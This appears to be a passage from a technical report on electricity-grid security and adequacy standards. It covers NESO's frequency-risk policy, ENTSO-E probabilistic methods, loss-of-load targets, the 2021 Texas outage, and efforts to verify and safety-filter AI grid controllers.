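The 2025 edition keeps the existing policy of guarding against every loss in the first class without adding controls to cover every loss in the other two. After any loss in the first class, frequency must stay between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz. Covering the second class would barely reduce the risk. Covering the third would sometimes take up to 3,000 MW of fast reserve, far more than the market can supply, so the £20 million estimate would probably be wrong if NESO tried to buy that much.

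In 2022, NESO estimated that guarding against double losses would cost £370 million, much more than it estimates now. It assumed then that power stations would have to change their output, but it now assumes fast reserve, mostly from batteries. A risk-based rule can cover a new class of failure once protection against it becomes cheap, whereas someone would have to amend a fixed N-1 list.

The largest saving in the 2025 edition comes from requiring less inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines that slows a fall in frequency. To add inertia, NESO typically pays a gas power station to run and a wind farm to cut its output. On the prices in NESO's model, each extra station costs about £39,000 an hour. NESO proposed lowering the minimum inertia from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, which would save £96 million a year. The expected interval between falls below 49.2 Hz would shorten only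 from 7.28 to 7.24 years, because fast reserve would do most of what inertia used to do.

NESO also proposed spending some of the saving on additional reserve. The last column shows the cost of each further 100 MW divided by the number of falls below 49.2 Hz it prevents. These values are approximate because NESO rounds the intervals.

| Additional reserve | Extra cost per year | Falls below 49.2 Hz | Falls below 48.8 Hz | Cost per 49.2 Hz fall prevented |
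|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | Once in 7 years | Once in 26 years | – |
| 100 MW | £1.61 million | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years | £26 million |
| 200 MW | £3.23 million | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years | £50 million |
| 300 MW | £4.84 million | Once in 28 years | Once in 31 years | £200 million |
| 400 MW | £6.45 million | Once in 30 years | Once in 32 years | £700 million |

NESO chose 200 MW because each further step would bring much less benefit. This choice implies that preventing a fall below 49.2 Hz is worth £50 million but not £200 million, although NESO never states a price. Nobody loses power at 49.2 Hz. Power cuts start at 48.8 Hz, and the 200 MW costs about £600 million for each one it prevents. If a cut disconnected 1,000 MW for an hour and lost load were valued at £10,000 per MWh, the cut would cost £10 million.

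The reserve may still be worth buying, because a power cut could grow into a national blackout if the automatic disconnections failed to stop the fall in frequency. NESO also wants the reserve market to grow before the Hinkley Point C nuclear station raises the largest single loss to 1,800 MW. But the calculation includes neither benefit, so another analyst could use the same method and choose 100 or 300 MW of reserve.

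### A fifteenfold change in one probability

For the 2025 edition, NESO reviewed the double losses from 2019 to 2024 and raised its estimate of how often the larger ones occur from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. As a result, it calculated that grid frequency would fall below 49.2 Hz once in 7.3 years without additional reserve, rather than once in 27 years.

NESO's reserve against single losses stayed the same, because NESO guards against all of them, however unlikely. This makes the policy fairly robust, since a bad probability estimate can't remove the basic protection. But the estimate that changed so much was for the class most like the 2019 power cut.

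In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026), Keith Bell, a professor of power systems whom Ofgem asked to review the report, questions how NESO models this class. He explains that NESO uses six years of data to count cases in which two or more units trip within ten minutes. NESO describes these as separate failures inside power stations, yet in 2019 a single network fault tripped both units. If such faults cause many double losses, the risk depends on how many units would fail to ride through a voltage dip. Past counts are a poor guide to that number when the generators on the grid are changing.

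The record of power cuts can't settle the matter either. Low frequency has triggered automatic disconnections only twice since 1990, in May 2008 and August 2019. If the true rate were once in 30 years, as NESO estimates with the additional reserve, two or more cuts in 35 years would happen about a third of the time. If it were once in ten years, two or fewer would be about as likely.

### Why Ofgem refused the report, then approved it

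The panel that oversees the security standard backed the 2025 edition by four votes, with three abstentions. Only about a third of the 15 respondents to Ofgem's consultation supported it. In December 2025, Ofgem declined to approve it because NESO had not shown quantitatively why its proposals struck an appropriate balance between cost and risk (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2025).

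Bell broadly agreed that Britain's grid could run with less inertia without unduly increasing risk. The review's main criticisms were of the evidence for the simulations and probabilities, and of the wording of the rules. NESO's method has no test for whether a given probability is acceptable. According to the standard, the report will define which frequency deviations are "infrequent" and "tolerable", but Bell found no clear definition of either.

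The standard also seems to define in two ways which events the operator must guard against. One part requires the operator to prevent unacceptable frequencies after a fault on a double-circuit line. Another requires the operator to use the approved report to decide which events to cover. Suppose a double-circuit fault cuts off a large power station and trips small generators nearby. NESO told Bell that it would put this event in a class for which the report requires no additional controls. Bell thinks the standard still requires the operator to protect against it. A formaliser would have to ask Ofgem which reading is correct.

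NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) answers some of the criticisms. It compares simulations with recorded events and explains that the control room uses the same modelling functions. A consultancy rebuilt the frequency simulation in different software and got the same results. This is good evidence that the code does what NESO intends, but it doesn't test the probabilities.

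Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved the policy on 28 May 2026. NESO is to lower the minimum inertia to 110 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, run a trial for at least ten weeks instead of the original five, and then lower the minimum to 102. It can pause or reverse the change if problems appear. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) cancelled the next annual edition because there was too little time to prepare it. The 2025 policy therefore stays in force until Ofgem approves a successor, which NESO must publish by 1 April 2027.

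Even the risk under the existing policy was unclear. In its refusal, Ofgem gave the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz as once in 23 years, but in its approval it gave once in 7.3 years. NESO's table suggests about once in 13 years, because the existing policy already included 100 MW of additional reserve.

A controller would not need these probabilities from minute to minute. It would receive a minimum inertia, a reserve requirement and a frequency range that must hold after any single-unit loss. A verifier can check all three. The probabilities matter when NESO and Ofgem set those numbers, with months available for debate.

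### Europe's deadline of December 2027

Article 44 of ACER's methodology for security analysis also requires TSOs to prepare for probabilistic risk assessment. They must report on progress every two years and propose a common method by 31 December 2027.

The first report, in 2021, mostly settled what data to collect and how to define a grid disturbance. ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) describes how the data is collected. TSOs report the location and cause of each fault, and whether the line reconnected automatically. ENTSO-E plans to combine these records with tower positions and historical data on wind, rain, snow and lightning.

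In 2022, 29 TSOs supplied fault data. ENTSO-E found that too many faults had unknown causes and that records were sparse for lines between 100 and 150 kV, many of which belong to companies other than the TSOs. Of the 21 TSOs that answered a survey in 2023, nine recorded the weather at the time of a failure and eight calculated the energy that customers would lose.

The first probability model that ENTSO-E chose to test was VAFFEL, which Statnett built in Norway to forecast line failures hour by hour:

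1. Calculate the average annual failure rate for all overhead lines at a given voltage.
2. Adjust it for each line using that line's own record. A line that has never failed still gets a rate above zero.
3. Use past weather at each tower to estimate how the chance of failure rises with the severity of the weather on each segment of the line.
4. Apply the forecast to every segment and calculate the chance that at least one fails in the coming hour.

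If segments fail independently, the last step calculates the line's chance of failing as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that segment i fails. For example, if a gale gives each of 40 segments a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the line has about a 1% chance of failing in that hour, which is the storm rate used in the two-area example. VAFFEL does not account for wind direction or where on the line past failures occurred, and it covers only overhead lines. Landsnet in Iceland also does its own probability calculations.

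To assess consequences, ENTSO-E proposes a step-by-step simulation much like the one it suggested for deciding whether a TSO may accept a cascade. TSOs would then estimate the energy not supplied and its cost. If the simulation shows a cascade, they would skip this estimate and assign a "very high" or infinite cost.

If a cascade is assigned an infinite cost, its probability no longer matters. In the two-area grid, losing one line at imports of 600 MW blacks out area B. If this counts as a cascade, the method rules out importing 600 MW even if lines fail once in a thousand years. If it doesn't, importing 600 MW instead of 400 MW saves $8,000 an hour, but the expected loss in calm weather is $8,400 an hour, so a slightly shorter blackout would make 600 MW worthwhile. ENTSO-E had not yet decided what counts as a cascade.

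Testing of VAFFEL was due to start in early 2024. By April 2025 the project team was developing a trial on models of real grids, according to the minutes of ENTSO-E's *85th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2025). The team still needed the models and experienced people to run them, and the committee asked Europe's regional coordination centres to share their models. When ENTSO-E announced the third progress report (December 2025), it listed advances in data collection, impact assessment and tests of the probability calculations.

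The deadline looks achievable, mainly because it applies only to a proposal. Regulators must then approve the method, and ENTSO-E expects TSOs to start using it only after 2027. The proposal is much less certain to contain an agreed limit on risk. ENTSO-E hopes that early use will help TSOs see how much risk they run now and agree on an acceptable level. That is a practical way to start, but TSOs could end up adopting whatever risk N-1 happens to leave as their new target.

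ENTSO-E says the method should complement N-1, not replace it. It could help TSOs decide which exceptional contingencies to list, or which remedial action to take first. But the 2023 report also suggests that a grid might count as secure even if an unlikely failure would cut off some customers. Much of the promised saving depends on accepting such cases. If N-1 always takes precedence, TSOs can use the new method to add protection, but not to remove protection that costs more than it is worth.

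### Which barriers remain

GARPUR's survey of operators found four main barriers to probabilistic methods: the methods took a lot of work, data were scarce, consequences were hard to model, and organisations were reluctant to change. Britain reduced the first three by limiting its rule to frequency, which lets NESO treat the whole country as a single point and describe consequences with a few thresholds. A European method has to calculate which lines will overload and which towns will lose power, across dozens of companies' grids.

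Computing time is a smaller problem than it was, since GARPUR's Icelandic pilot ran fast enough for a control room. But ENTSO-E had not established how long its method would take on regional models, or whether the method would first have to discard unlikely failures. Fault records are improving, though more years of data will help little with failures that have happened once or never. Lost energy remains difficult to estimate because it depends on how quickly each TSO can safely reconnect its equipment.

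Some operators are also still reluctant to change, and some of their reasons are sound. Operators told ENTSO-E that N-1 is easy to understand and therefore easier to trust. The new method would also require spending on staff and software. Some TSOs hesitate because their national rules are deterministic. If a risk calculation supports importing 500 MW but the national rule allows only 400 MW, an operator who follows the calculation breaks the rule.

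## Set the target for enough generation: one day in ten years

In most of North America, the adequacy target is that a shortage of generation should cut power to customers on no more than one day in ten years. This target determines the reserve margin, the capacity planners want beyond forecast peak demand. *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2011) describes the target as the main, if not the only, basis the industry has used for reserve margins.

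### Loss-of-load expectation with three generators

The usual measure is the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE). In its original form, it is the expected number of days a year on which the available capacity is less than the day's peak demand:

LOLE = Σ P(available capacity on day d < peak demand on day d), summed over the days of the year

Suppose area B can always import 400 MW and has three local generators of 150 MW each. Demand reaches 700 MW for four hours on 20 cold evenings a year and stays below 400 MW the rest of the time. Each generator has a 10% chance of being out of service on any evening, independently of the others, and one that is out stays out all evening.

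B needs at least two of its three generators to supply 700 MW. The chance that exactly two are out is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.027, and the chance that all three are out is 0.1³, or 0.001. Each cold evening therefore has a 0.028 chance of a shortage. With 20 such evenings a year, the LOLE is 0.56 days a year.

Loss-of-load hours (LOLH) measure the expected hours of shortage. Each shortage lasts four hours, so LOLH is 2.24 hours a year. Expected unserved energy (EUE) also accounts for the size of each shortage. B is short by 150 MW when two generators are out and by 300 MW when all three are, so over the 80 cold hours EUE is 80 × (0.027 × 150 + 0.001 × 300), or 348 MWh a year.

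| Generators in B | LOLE (days a year) | LOLH (hours a year) | EUE (MWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 15.2 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 348 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.30 | 46 |

### What "one day" means

Planners have read "one day in ten years" as 0.1 shortage days a year, one shortage event in ten years, or 24 hours of shortage in ten years, which is 2.4 hours a year. With three generators, area B meets the 2.4-hour limit but has more than five times as many shortage days as the first reading allows. A fourth generator would bring it within that limit too. If new capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt a year, meeting the first reading instead of the third would cost an extra $15 million a year.

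*Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2022) traces the conversion of 0.1 days a year into 2.4 hours a year to a misunderstanding. Early studies only compared each day's peak with the available capacity, so a "day" meant a day with a shortage of any length. When hourly studies became practical, people took a "day" to mean 24 hours of shortage. A grid that meets 0.1 days a year always meets 2.4 hours a year, because no day has more than 24 hours. The reverse is false, because 24 hours of shortage in ten years could be spread over 24 different days.

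Counting events instead of days can make the target stricter or looser. A shortage that continues past midnight is one event on two days, whereas separate shortages in the morning and evening are two events on one day.

American grid operators have used all three readings. Newell, Hagerty and colleagues (2020), in *Alternative RA Metrics, and RA Construct Elements*, found that PJM counted days, MISO, New York and New England counted events, and the Southwest Power Pool used 2.4 hours a year. The operators also defined the start of a shortage differently. In MISO's studies, a shortage began only after operators had used all their operating reserves. In PJM's, it began earlier, while operators still had their ten-minute reserves and could still lower the voltage to reduce demand. According to Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements*,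 differences in definitions and accounting changed reserve margins by more than five percentage points.

The confusion continues. *ODITY Threshold Interpretations* (2022), from WECC, the regional body for the western grid, explains one day in ten years as 24 hours in ten years. In a 2026 legal filing, the Attorney General of Washington treated 0.1 events and 2.4 hours a year as two forms of the same standard.

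### Where the ten years came from

Billinton and Chu, in *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, searched the early engineering papers to find where the target of one day in ten years came from and whether anyone had justified it. They start with four papers from a 1947 conference in Chicago. One, by G. Calabrese, set out the basic method and illustrated it with daily shortage probabilities from 0.00001 to 0.001, but didn't recommend any of them. H. P. Seelye suggested that a shortage once in 20, 30 or 50 years might be reasonable. E. S. Loane and C. W. Watchorn put the acceptable range between one day in 27 years and one day in 88 years, and implied that one day in 8.66 years would be undesirable.

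By 1950, Watchorn considered one day in eight to ten years reasonable and used 8.66 years in a worked example. In a published discussion that year, Watchorn called one day in ten years "both reasonable and adequate" and cited three of Watchorn's own papers. Billinton and Chu checked those papers and found that they recommended the figure without giving a reason. In 1957, Watchorn suggested that the figure was close to what an economic standard would give, but again did not show why.

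Other engineers used different values during the 1950s. M. J. Steinberg used one day in seven years. Calabrese considered one day in 50 years satisfactory, but counted only shortages that remained after operators had lowered the voltage. L. K. Kirchmayer and colleagues planned for one day in ten years in 1957, but called for a better standard that would weigh the cost of outages against the cost of preventing them.

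From about 1960, nearly every paper that Billinton and Chu reviewed used one day in ten years. In 1960, Watchorn described it as generally accepted but conceded that the potential savings might justify abandoning it. A.D. Little's *SPS Effects On Electric Industry* (1977) lists it as the design target of most American power pools. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) later approved a mandatory standard that requires planners in ReliabilityFirst's region to use it in their annual assessments.

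The number therefore came from experienced engineers' judgment, and utilities adopted it by convention. Stephen and colleagues call it arbitrary. The risk it represents also depends on the study's assumptions. Billinton and Chu point out that adding uncertainty about future demand raises the calculated LOLE of the same grid, so two planners can both report 0.1 days a year for grids with quite different risks.

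### What the target implies about the cost of an outage

An extra megawatt of capacity that always works supplies one more megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage. It is worth building if those megawatt-hours are worth more to customers than the capacity costs. The efficient number of shortage hours is therefore

H = C / VOLL

where C is the yearly cost of a megawatt of new capacity and VOLL is the value of lost load. At $100,000 per MW-year and $10,000 per MWh, H is 10 hours a year.

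If a typical shortage lasts three hours, one day in ten years comes to 0.3 hours of shortage a year. That target is efficient only if VOLL is about $333,000 per MWh. If the standard is read as 2.4 hours a year, the implied VOLL is about $42,000 per MWh.

Generators come in large blocks, so the comparison for area B is less extreme. The third generator avoids 2,052 MWh of lost load a year for $15 million, or about $7,300 per MWh, so it is worth building at a VOLL of $10,000 per MWh. The fourth avoids only 302 MWh a year, at a cost of about $50,000 per MWh, so it is not worth building. With the fourth generator running, shortages fall to 0.3 hours a year, and the $333,000 figure applies to any megawatt added after that.

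Newell, Spees and colleagues (2014) carried out a much fuller version of this test in *Estimating the Economically Optimal Reserve Margin in ERCOT*, for the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs across most of the state. They simulated 7,500 years of operation at each of a range of reserve margins and added up the costs of power stations, fuel, emergency measures and outages.

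| Target | Reserve margin needed | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours a year | 9.1% | 8.2–11.1% |
| 0.001% of demand unserved | 9.6% | 8.4–11.6% |
| Lowest total cost | 10.2% | 9.3–11.5% |
| 0.1 events a year | 14.1% | 12.6–16.1% |

The traditional target required a reserve margin almost four percentage points above the cheapest one. But the simple ratio C / VOLL ignores the cost of running short of reserves or paying factories to shut down before anyone loses power. At a margin of 9.6%, the simulated grid shed load for about two hours a year. The cheapest margin was slightly higher, so it allowed even less load shedding, well below the 10 hours in the simple example.

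TIEC, a group of large industrial electricity users in Texas, later told the state's regulator that a standard with no economic basis would be "plucked out of thin air". TIEC has a good case about the target's history. Whether the target is also too strict depends on how well the simulations represent the worst years.

### Reasons to aim higher

A reserve margin above the cheapest one gives extra protection against shortages at little added cost. In the Texas study, raising the margin from 10.2% to 14.1% added about $100 million a year to total costs of more than $35 billion, or roughly 0.3%. Ontario Hydro, then the province's main utility, also found that total cost changed little over a range of reliability levels. It chose the more reliable end of that range because having too little reserve costs more than having too much, and because its model left out some risks.

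Averages also don't show how bad a single year can be. A regulator may reasonably pay to avoid a small chance of a disaster, just as a household insures against fire. Newell and colleagues' estimate of the optimum excludes risk aversion, and they note that political reactions to shortages could impose further costs. An official is also unlikely to get credit for saving customers 0.3% if a long blackout follows.

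The strongest technical argument concerns failures with a common cause. The calculation for area B multiplied probabilities, which is valid only if the generators fail independently. During severe cold on the evening of 7 January 2014, 40,200 MW of generation in PJM was out of service, 22% of the total, including 9,300 MW because gas supplies were interrupted. Brattle Group's *Capturing Evolving Resource Adequacy Challenges in Market and Planning Simulations* (2026) warns that studies that use a constant outage rate can understate the risk in heat waves and cold snaps.

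Suppose each generator in area B has a 30% chance of being out on each of the four coldest evenings and a 5% chance on each of the other 16. The average is still 10%, but with four generators, LOLE rises from 0.074 to 0.34 days a year, and the grid no longer meets the target. The fourth generator now avoids 429 MWh of unserved energy a year instead of 302, at a cost of about $35,000 per MWh.

Correlated failures can therefore justify capacity that looked wasteful before. But if new generators are as vulnerable to the cold as the old ones, area B needs six in total to meet 0.1 days a year. Protecting the original four against the cold, so that their outage rate never exceeded 10%, would meet the same target with two fewer generators. A strict LOLE target can't reliably compensate for a model that omits the cold, because planners may respond by buying more of the equipment that the cold disables.

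### February 2021 in Texas

In February 2021, a winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment across Texas while heating pushed up demand. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect as much as 20,000 MW of load, and the disconnections lasted about 70 hours, over three calendar days. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages among neighbourhoods, but many could not because the cuts were too large, and some homes had no power for days. Millions of people were affected, and more than 200 died in the storm.

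If a storm like this happened once in ten years and there were no other shortages, the grid would meet a standard of one event in ten years. It would fail the test of 0.1 days a year, because it would average 0.3 days, and the test of 2.4 hours a year, because it would average 7 hours. A two-hour shortage of 500 MW on a summer evening would also count as one event, although it would leave 1,000 MWh unserved and the storm could leave more than a million.

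EUE reflects that difference in size but still averages over time. One million MWh lost once in ten years gives the same EUE as 100,000 MWh lost every year in short, manageable cuts. For a household, three days without heating is much worse than the same number of hours spread over a decade. A target for average losses therefore needs a separate limit on extreme events.

The Texas legislature responded in 2021 with a law that told the Public Utility Commission to set reliability requirements, and the commission adopted a standard in September 2024. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* contains three conditions, which in simplified form are:

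1. E[N] ≤ 0.1
2. P(D ≥ 12 hours) ≤ 1%
3. P(M ≥ M_safe) ≤ 1%

N is the number of shortages a year, D is the length of the longest shortage in a simulation, and M is the most load shed in any hour. M_safe is the most load shedding that utilities can safely rotate among customers, and ERCOT has to recalculate it every year. A repeat of 2021 would exceed the limits on both length and size.

With the 1% tolerance, a three-day blackout once a century could still be compliant if each simulation covers one year. ERCOT's *Reliability Standard* (2026), a public summary, leaves out the tolerance and describes the limits as applying to the maximum across all simulated outcomes. Under that version, a single bad result in 7,500 would mean failure, and running more simulations would make the standard harder to meet. Anyone who formalised the summary would therefore write a different rule from the one in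 force.

The result of the test also depends on its assumptions. ERCOT must propose how many past years of weather to simulate and how much the state's weatherproofing rules will reduce outages. Both affect how often the model produces outages like those of 2021. The commission reviews these assumptions after public comment, but it can't observe the effect of weatherproofing until another severe storm.

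### Standards in other places

*Economic considerations for setting reliability standards for the wholesale power market* (Frayer, Chung and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a metric, which is a way of measuring reliability, from a standard, which is the value a regulator requires. Regions differ in both.

| Region | Standard | What the metric leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 0.1 days a year | Length within a day, and depth |
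| MISO | 0.1 events a year | Length and depth |
| Texas | 0.1 events a year, with limits on length and depth | Total energy lost |
| Great Britain | 3 hours a year | Depth |
| European Union | Set nationally, in hours a year | Depth |
| Australia's main grid | 0.002% of yearly demand unserved | Whether the loss comes all at once |

With three generators, Area B would pass in Great Britain but not in Australia. Its expected loss is 348 MWh, which exceeds Australia's limit of 0.002% of annual demand, or about 61 MWh if demand averages 350 MW over the year. With four generators, it would pass both tests.

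The European Union comes closest to using the economic test. In 2020 ACER prescribed a method that derives each country's standard from VOLL and the cost of new capacity. ENTSO-E's *European Resource Adequacy Assessment* (2025) lists standards from 1 hour a year in Sweden to 15 in Cyprus, with 2.8 in Germany and 3 in France. If new capacity cost $100,000 per MW-year, a standard of 1 hour would imply a VOLL of $100,000 per MWh and a standard of 15 hours about $6,700, though the cost of capacity also varies between countries. Each standard has a stated justification, which one day in ten years never had, but it depends on VOLL, which is difficult to estimate.

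After a survey of customers, the Texas commission set the value of lost load (VOLL) at $35,000 per MWh for planning. If capacity costs $100,000 per MW-year, the efficient level of shortage is about 2.9 hours a year, close to Great Britain's standard. The commission nevertheless kept its limit of 0.1 shortage events a year, and uses VOLL to weigh the benefits of improvements.

Many grids are not expected to meet their targets. In ENTSO-E's assessment, expected shortages exceed national limits in many countries in the years studied between 2028 and 2035. In May 2025, the European Commission opened a faster route to approval for capacity mechanisms, which pay power stations and other resources to be available. In North America, NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Henry) found adequacy risks in 13 of 23 areas.

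Texas began its first assessment under the new standard in 2026, and the main difficulty has been the demand forecast. In April, ERCOT's required method produced about 368,000 MW of potential load, compared with peak demand of about 78,000 MW in May. Few people in the industry found the April figure credible. According to ERCOT (2026), the commission told it on 18 June to base the forecast on large projects that had passed a new screening process, which delayed the assessment. In August, officials said that a pause on new data-centre connections could affect both the forecast and the assessment (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

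## Check an AI controller against the specification

Adequacy targets apply to planners rather than to an AI controller, which can't build power stations. The controller has to obey the security rules with whatever plant is working that day. Since 2019, researchers have tried to prove that neural networks obey parts of those rules. Others test controllers in simulation or put a check between the neural network and the grid.

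### Proofs about neural networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, started with neural networks that only label a grid state as safe or unsafe. In the usual design, each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. One yes-or-no variable per neuron can record which case applies. An optimisation program can then search a whole range of inputs, rather than a sample, for one that changes the label.

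The labels covered N-1 in the DC model, with six line outages on a 9-bus grid and 24 on a 162-bus grid. For the smaller grid, a proof that took about two seconds showed that one network labelled as safe every state with load, wind and generation all in the lowest 32.7% of their ranges. But those states included an unsafe one, at 31.7%. The proof was still valid, because it covered only which labels the network gives, not whether they are correct. Such searches also find inputs that a network mislabels. After the network was retrained on 1,152 of them, its accuracy on the 9-bus grid rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

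A neural network that chooses the dispatch can break grid limits. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the exact worst violations for such networks, using the DC model with no equipment out of service. On a 118-bus grid, the largest line overload in 100,000 sampled cases was about 16 MW, but the exact calculation found one of 511 MW. The worst breach of a generator limit was 998 MW, or 23.5% of the grid's maximum load. The worst inputs lay at the edges of the permitted range of loads, so a network performs better when trained on a wider range than it will meet in use.

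Later work tried to reduce the worst case during training. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, built the physical equations into the training. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used the full AC equations and penalised the network for its provable worst case. On a 57-bus grid, they proved that one network never overloads a line. On a 793-bus grid, their training cut the bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 times nominal voltage. That bound is still far too loose for a control room, because if the lower limit is 92% of nominal, the proof rules out only voltages below 57%.

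The true worst case may be much better, since the largest voltage violation in that network's test cases was 0.05 times nominal. Fast verification methods calculate a range for each quantity and can lose information about how the quantities are related. Suppose load in area B is between 600 and 700 MW, and a controller always sets local generation to the load minus 400 MW. Imports are then always 400 MW. Simple interval arithmetic treats load and generation as independent, so it combines the load range with a generation range of 200 to 300 MW and puts imports between 300 and 500 MW. Splitting the load range into ten parts narrows the answer to between 390 and 410 MW. Giraud and colleagues used a more refined method that also splits the problem, but they stopped each search after 100 to 300 seconds.

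*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) applies interval arithmetic to a grid with 8,316 buses and 6,289 possible failures. It proves an upper bound on the economic value of any dispatch after penalties for overloads. If the bound is negative, no dispatch is worth running under the competition's rules. On grids small enough to solve exactly, the bound was within 4% of the true optimum on average, though one case was 23% off. This is the largest N-1 result of the four, but it does not involve a controller.

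| Study | Largest grid | N-1 included? | What the proof bounds | Worst violation on that grid | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 buses, DC | 24 line outages | The region that a network labels unsafe | Not measured; the network puts the edge of the region at 65.2% of the input range, the true edge is 66.2% | 22 seconds on a laptop |
| Venzke, Qu and colleagues | 300 buses, DC | No | The violation for any load from 60% to 100% of maximum | 3,659 MW (generators), 3,449 MW (lines) | About 5 minutes on a laptop, averaged over all grids |
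| Giraud and colleagues | 793 buses, AC | No | The violation for any load from 60% to 100% of nominal | At most 0.35 times nominal voltage | Capped at 300 seconds |
| Tekeler and colleagues | 8,316 buses, DC | 6,289 failures | The value of the best dispatch | Not measured; overloads carry a penalty | 24 seconds per time step on a graphics processor |

### What the proof would cover

For a network that chooses the dispatch, a proof of N-1 compliance would have this form:

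∀ s ∈ S, ∀ c ∈ C : x(s, π(s), c) ∈ L

Here π is the trained network, S is the range of situations, and x is the state that the model predicts after failure c. None of the four studies proves this property. Only two of them verify a dispatch, and those two leave out failures, which the other two include.

Even a complete proof would apply only to the neural network, grid model, contingency list and limits it was done for. Retraining the network would void the proof, and a change in the grid might too, because both dispatch studies assume a fixed layout. For example, a proof for the two-area grid with three lines in service would not cover a day when one of them is out for maintenance and the N-1 limit falls from 400 to 200 MW.

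The guarantee also holds only for the range of loads checked. A range from 60% to 100% of maximum covers demand in area B from 420 to 700 MW. On a mild night with demand of 380 MW, the controller would run without a guarantee.

### Filters that correct a proposed action

Engineers can check each action an AI controller proposes before it takes effect, instead of proving that the controller is always right. The check then has to cover only the present situation, as a control room's contingency analysis already does.

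Some filters repair the action. The method in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) adjusts a proposed dispatch until supply equals demand and every generator is within its limits. This repair doesn't guarantee that the lines stay within theirs. If a neural network outputs 390 MW of imports and 290 MW of local generation, area B is 20 MW short. A repair that covers 15 MW of the shortfall from area A raises imports to 405 MW, which violates N-1.

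Another approach starts from a dispatch known to be safe and moves towards the proposal. Suppose 300 MW of imports passes the N-1 test and the neural network proposes 480 MW. The filter tries the midpoint, 390 MW, which passes. It then tries 435 MW, which fails, and keeps halving the gap until it settles just below 400 MW. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of search for small devices such as batteries. The hard part is finding the safe starting point. An earlier method used a neural network to suggest one but couldn't guarantee that it was safe.

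Filters that only veto actions are weaker. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests one that simulates the next step and blocks any action predicted to overload a line. After a forced line outage on a 14-bus grid, a learned controller lasted an average of 50 of 200 steps without the filter and 158 with it. Malik describes the loading limit as a hard constraint, but peak loading with the filter still averaged 114%. A redesigned controller with the same kind of filter lasted all 200 steps, with an average peak of 85%. These figures are weak evidence because they come from 20 runs and the paper appears unfinished.

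The overloads occur because the filter replaces a blocked action with doing nothing, which may be dangerous after an outage. If the two-area grid is importing 600 MW when a line fails, the filter can no longer prevent the overload. It would have had to reject the 600 MW import beforehand, by testing the loss of each line as well as the present flows.

Filters also need a fast model of the grid. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes GENCO, a neural network that calculates grid states. Its developers tested it with up to 20 components out of service, and its results typically violated conservation of power about a third as much as DC solvers' results did. But a filter built on GENCO could still allow a bad action in a rare case where GENCO's error is large.

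### The grid-control contests

The largest public trials of AI grid controllers are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French TSO, RTE, organises with partners. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 2020 edition. Each program ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps, and the run ended if any customer lost power. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, while the other track varied the share of renewable generation. A program scored 0 for matching a controller that did nothing, 80 for completing the week and up to 100 for also cutting costs.

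A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. Nine of the 24 test weeks in the first track and seven in the second remained unfinished. All of the top ten programs in each track, including the learned controllers, checked candidate actions by simulating them before choosing one. A program without machine learning came second in the renewables track.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) is not enough without some rules from grid engineering. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 contest, a controller that combines optimisation with short simulations. The controller completed 189 of 208 test weeks on a 118-bus grid, and 99% of its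 decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. The team also tried learned components but detected no benefit from them.

Failing in 19 of 208 weeks would be unacceptable on a real grid, but the contest is harsher than reality because it schedules attacks in each of three regions about every 32 hours. It is more lenient than N-1 in one respect, since a program can spend the whole week in the alert state and still get full marks for survival if the opponent never attacks a line that the grid can't survive losing.

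ARIA has funded SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project on controlling electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. These devices are too numerous for one central program to dispatch, so the alternative is to train many cooperating controllers. According to the university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, grid operators have not adopted such controllers because they lack safety guarantees. To address this, the project set out to develop safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform that could work with ARIA's gatekeeper.

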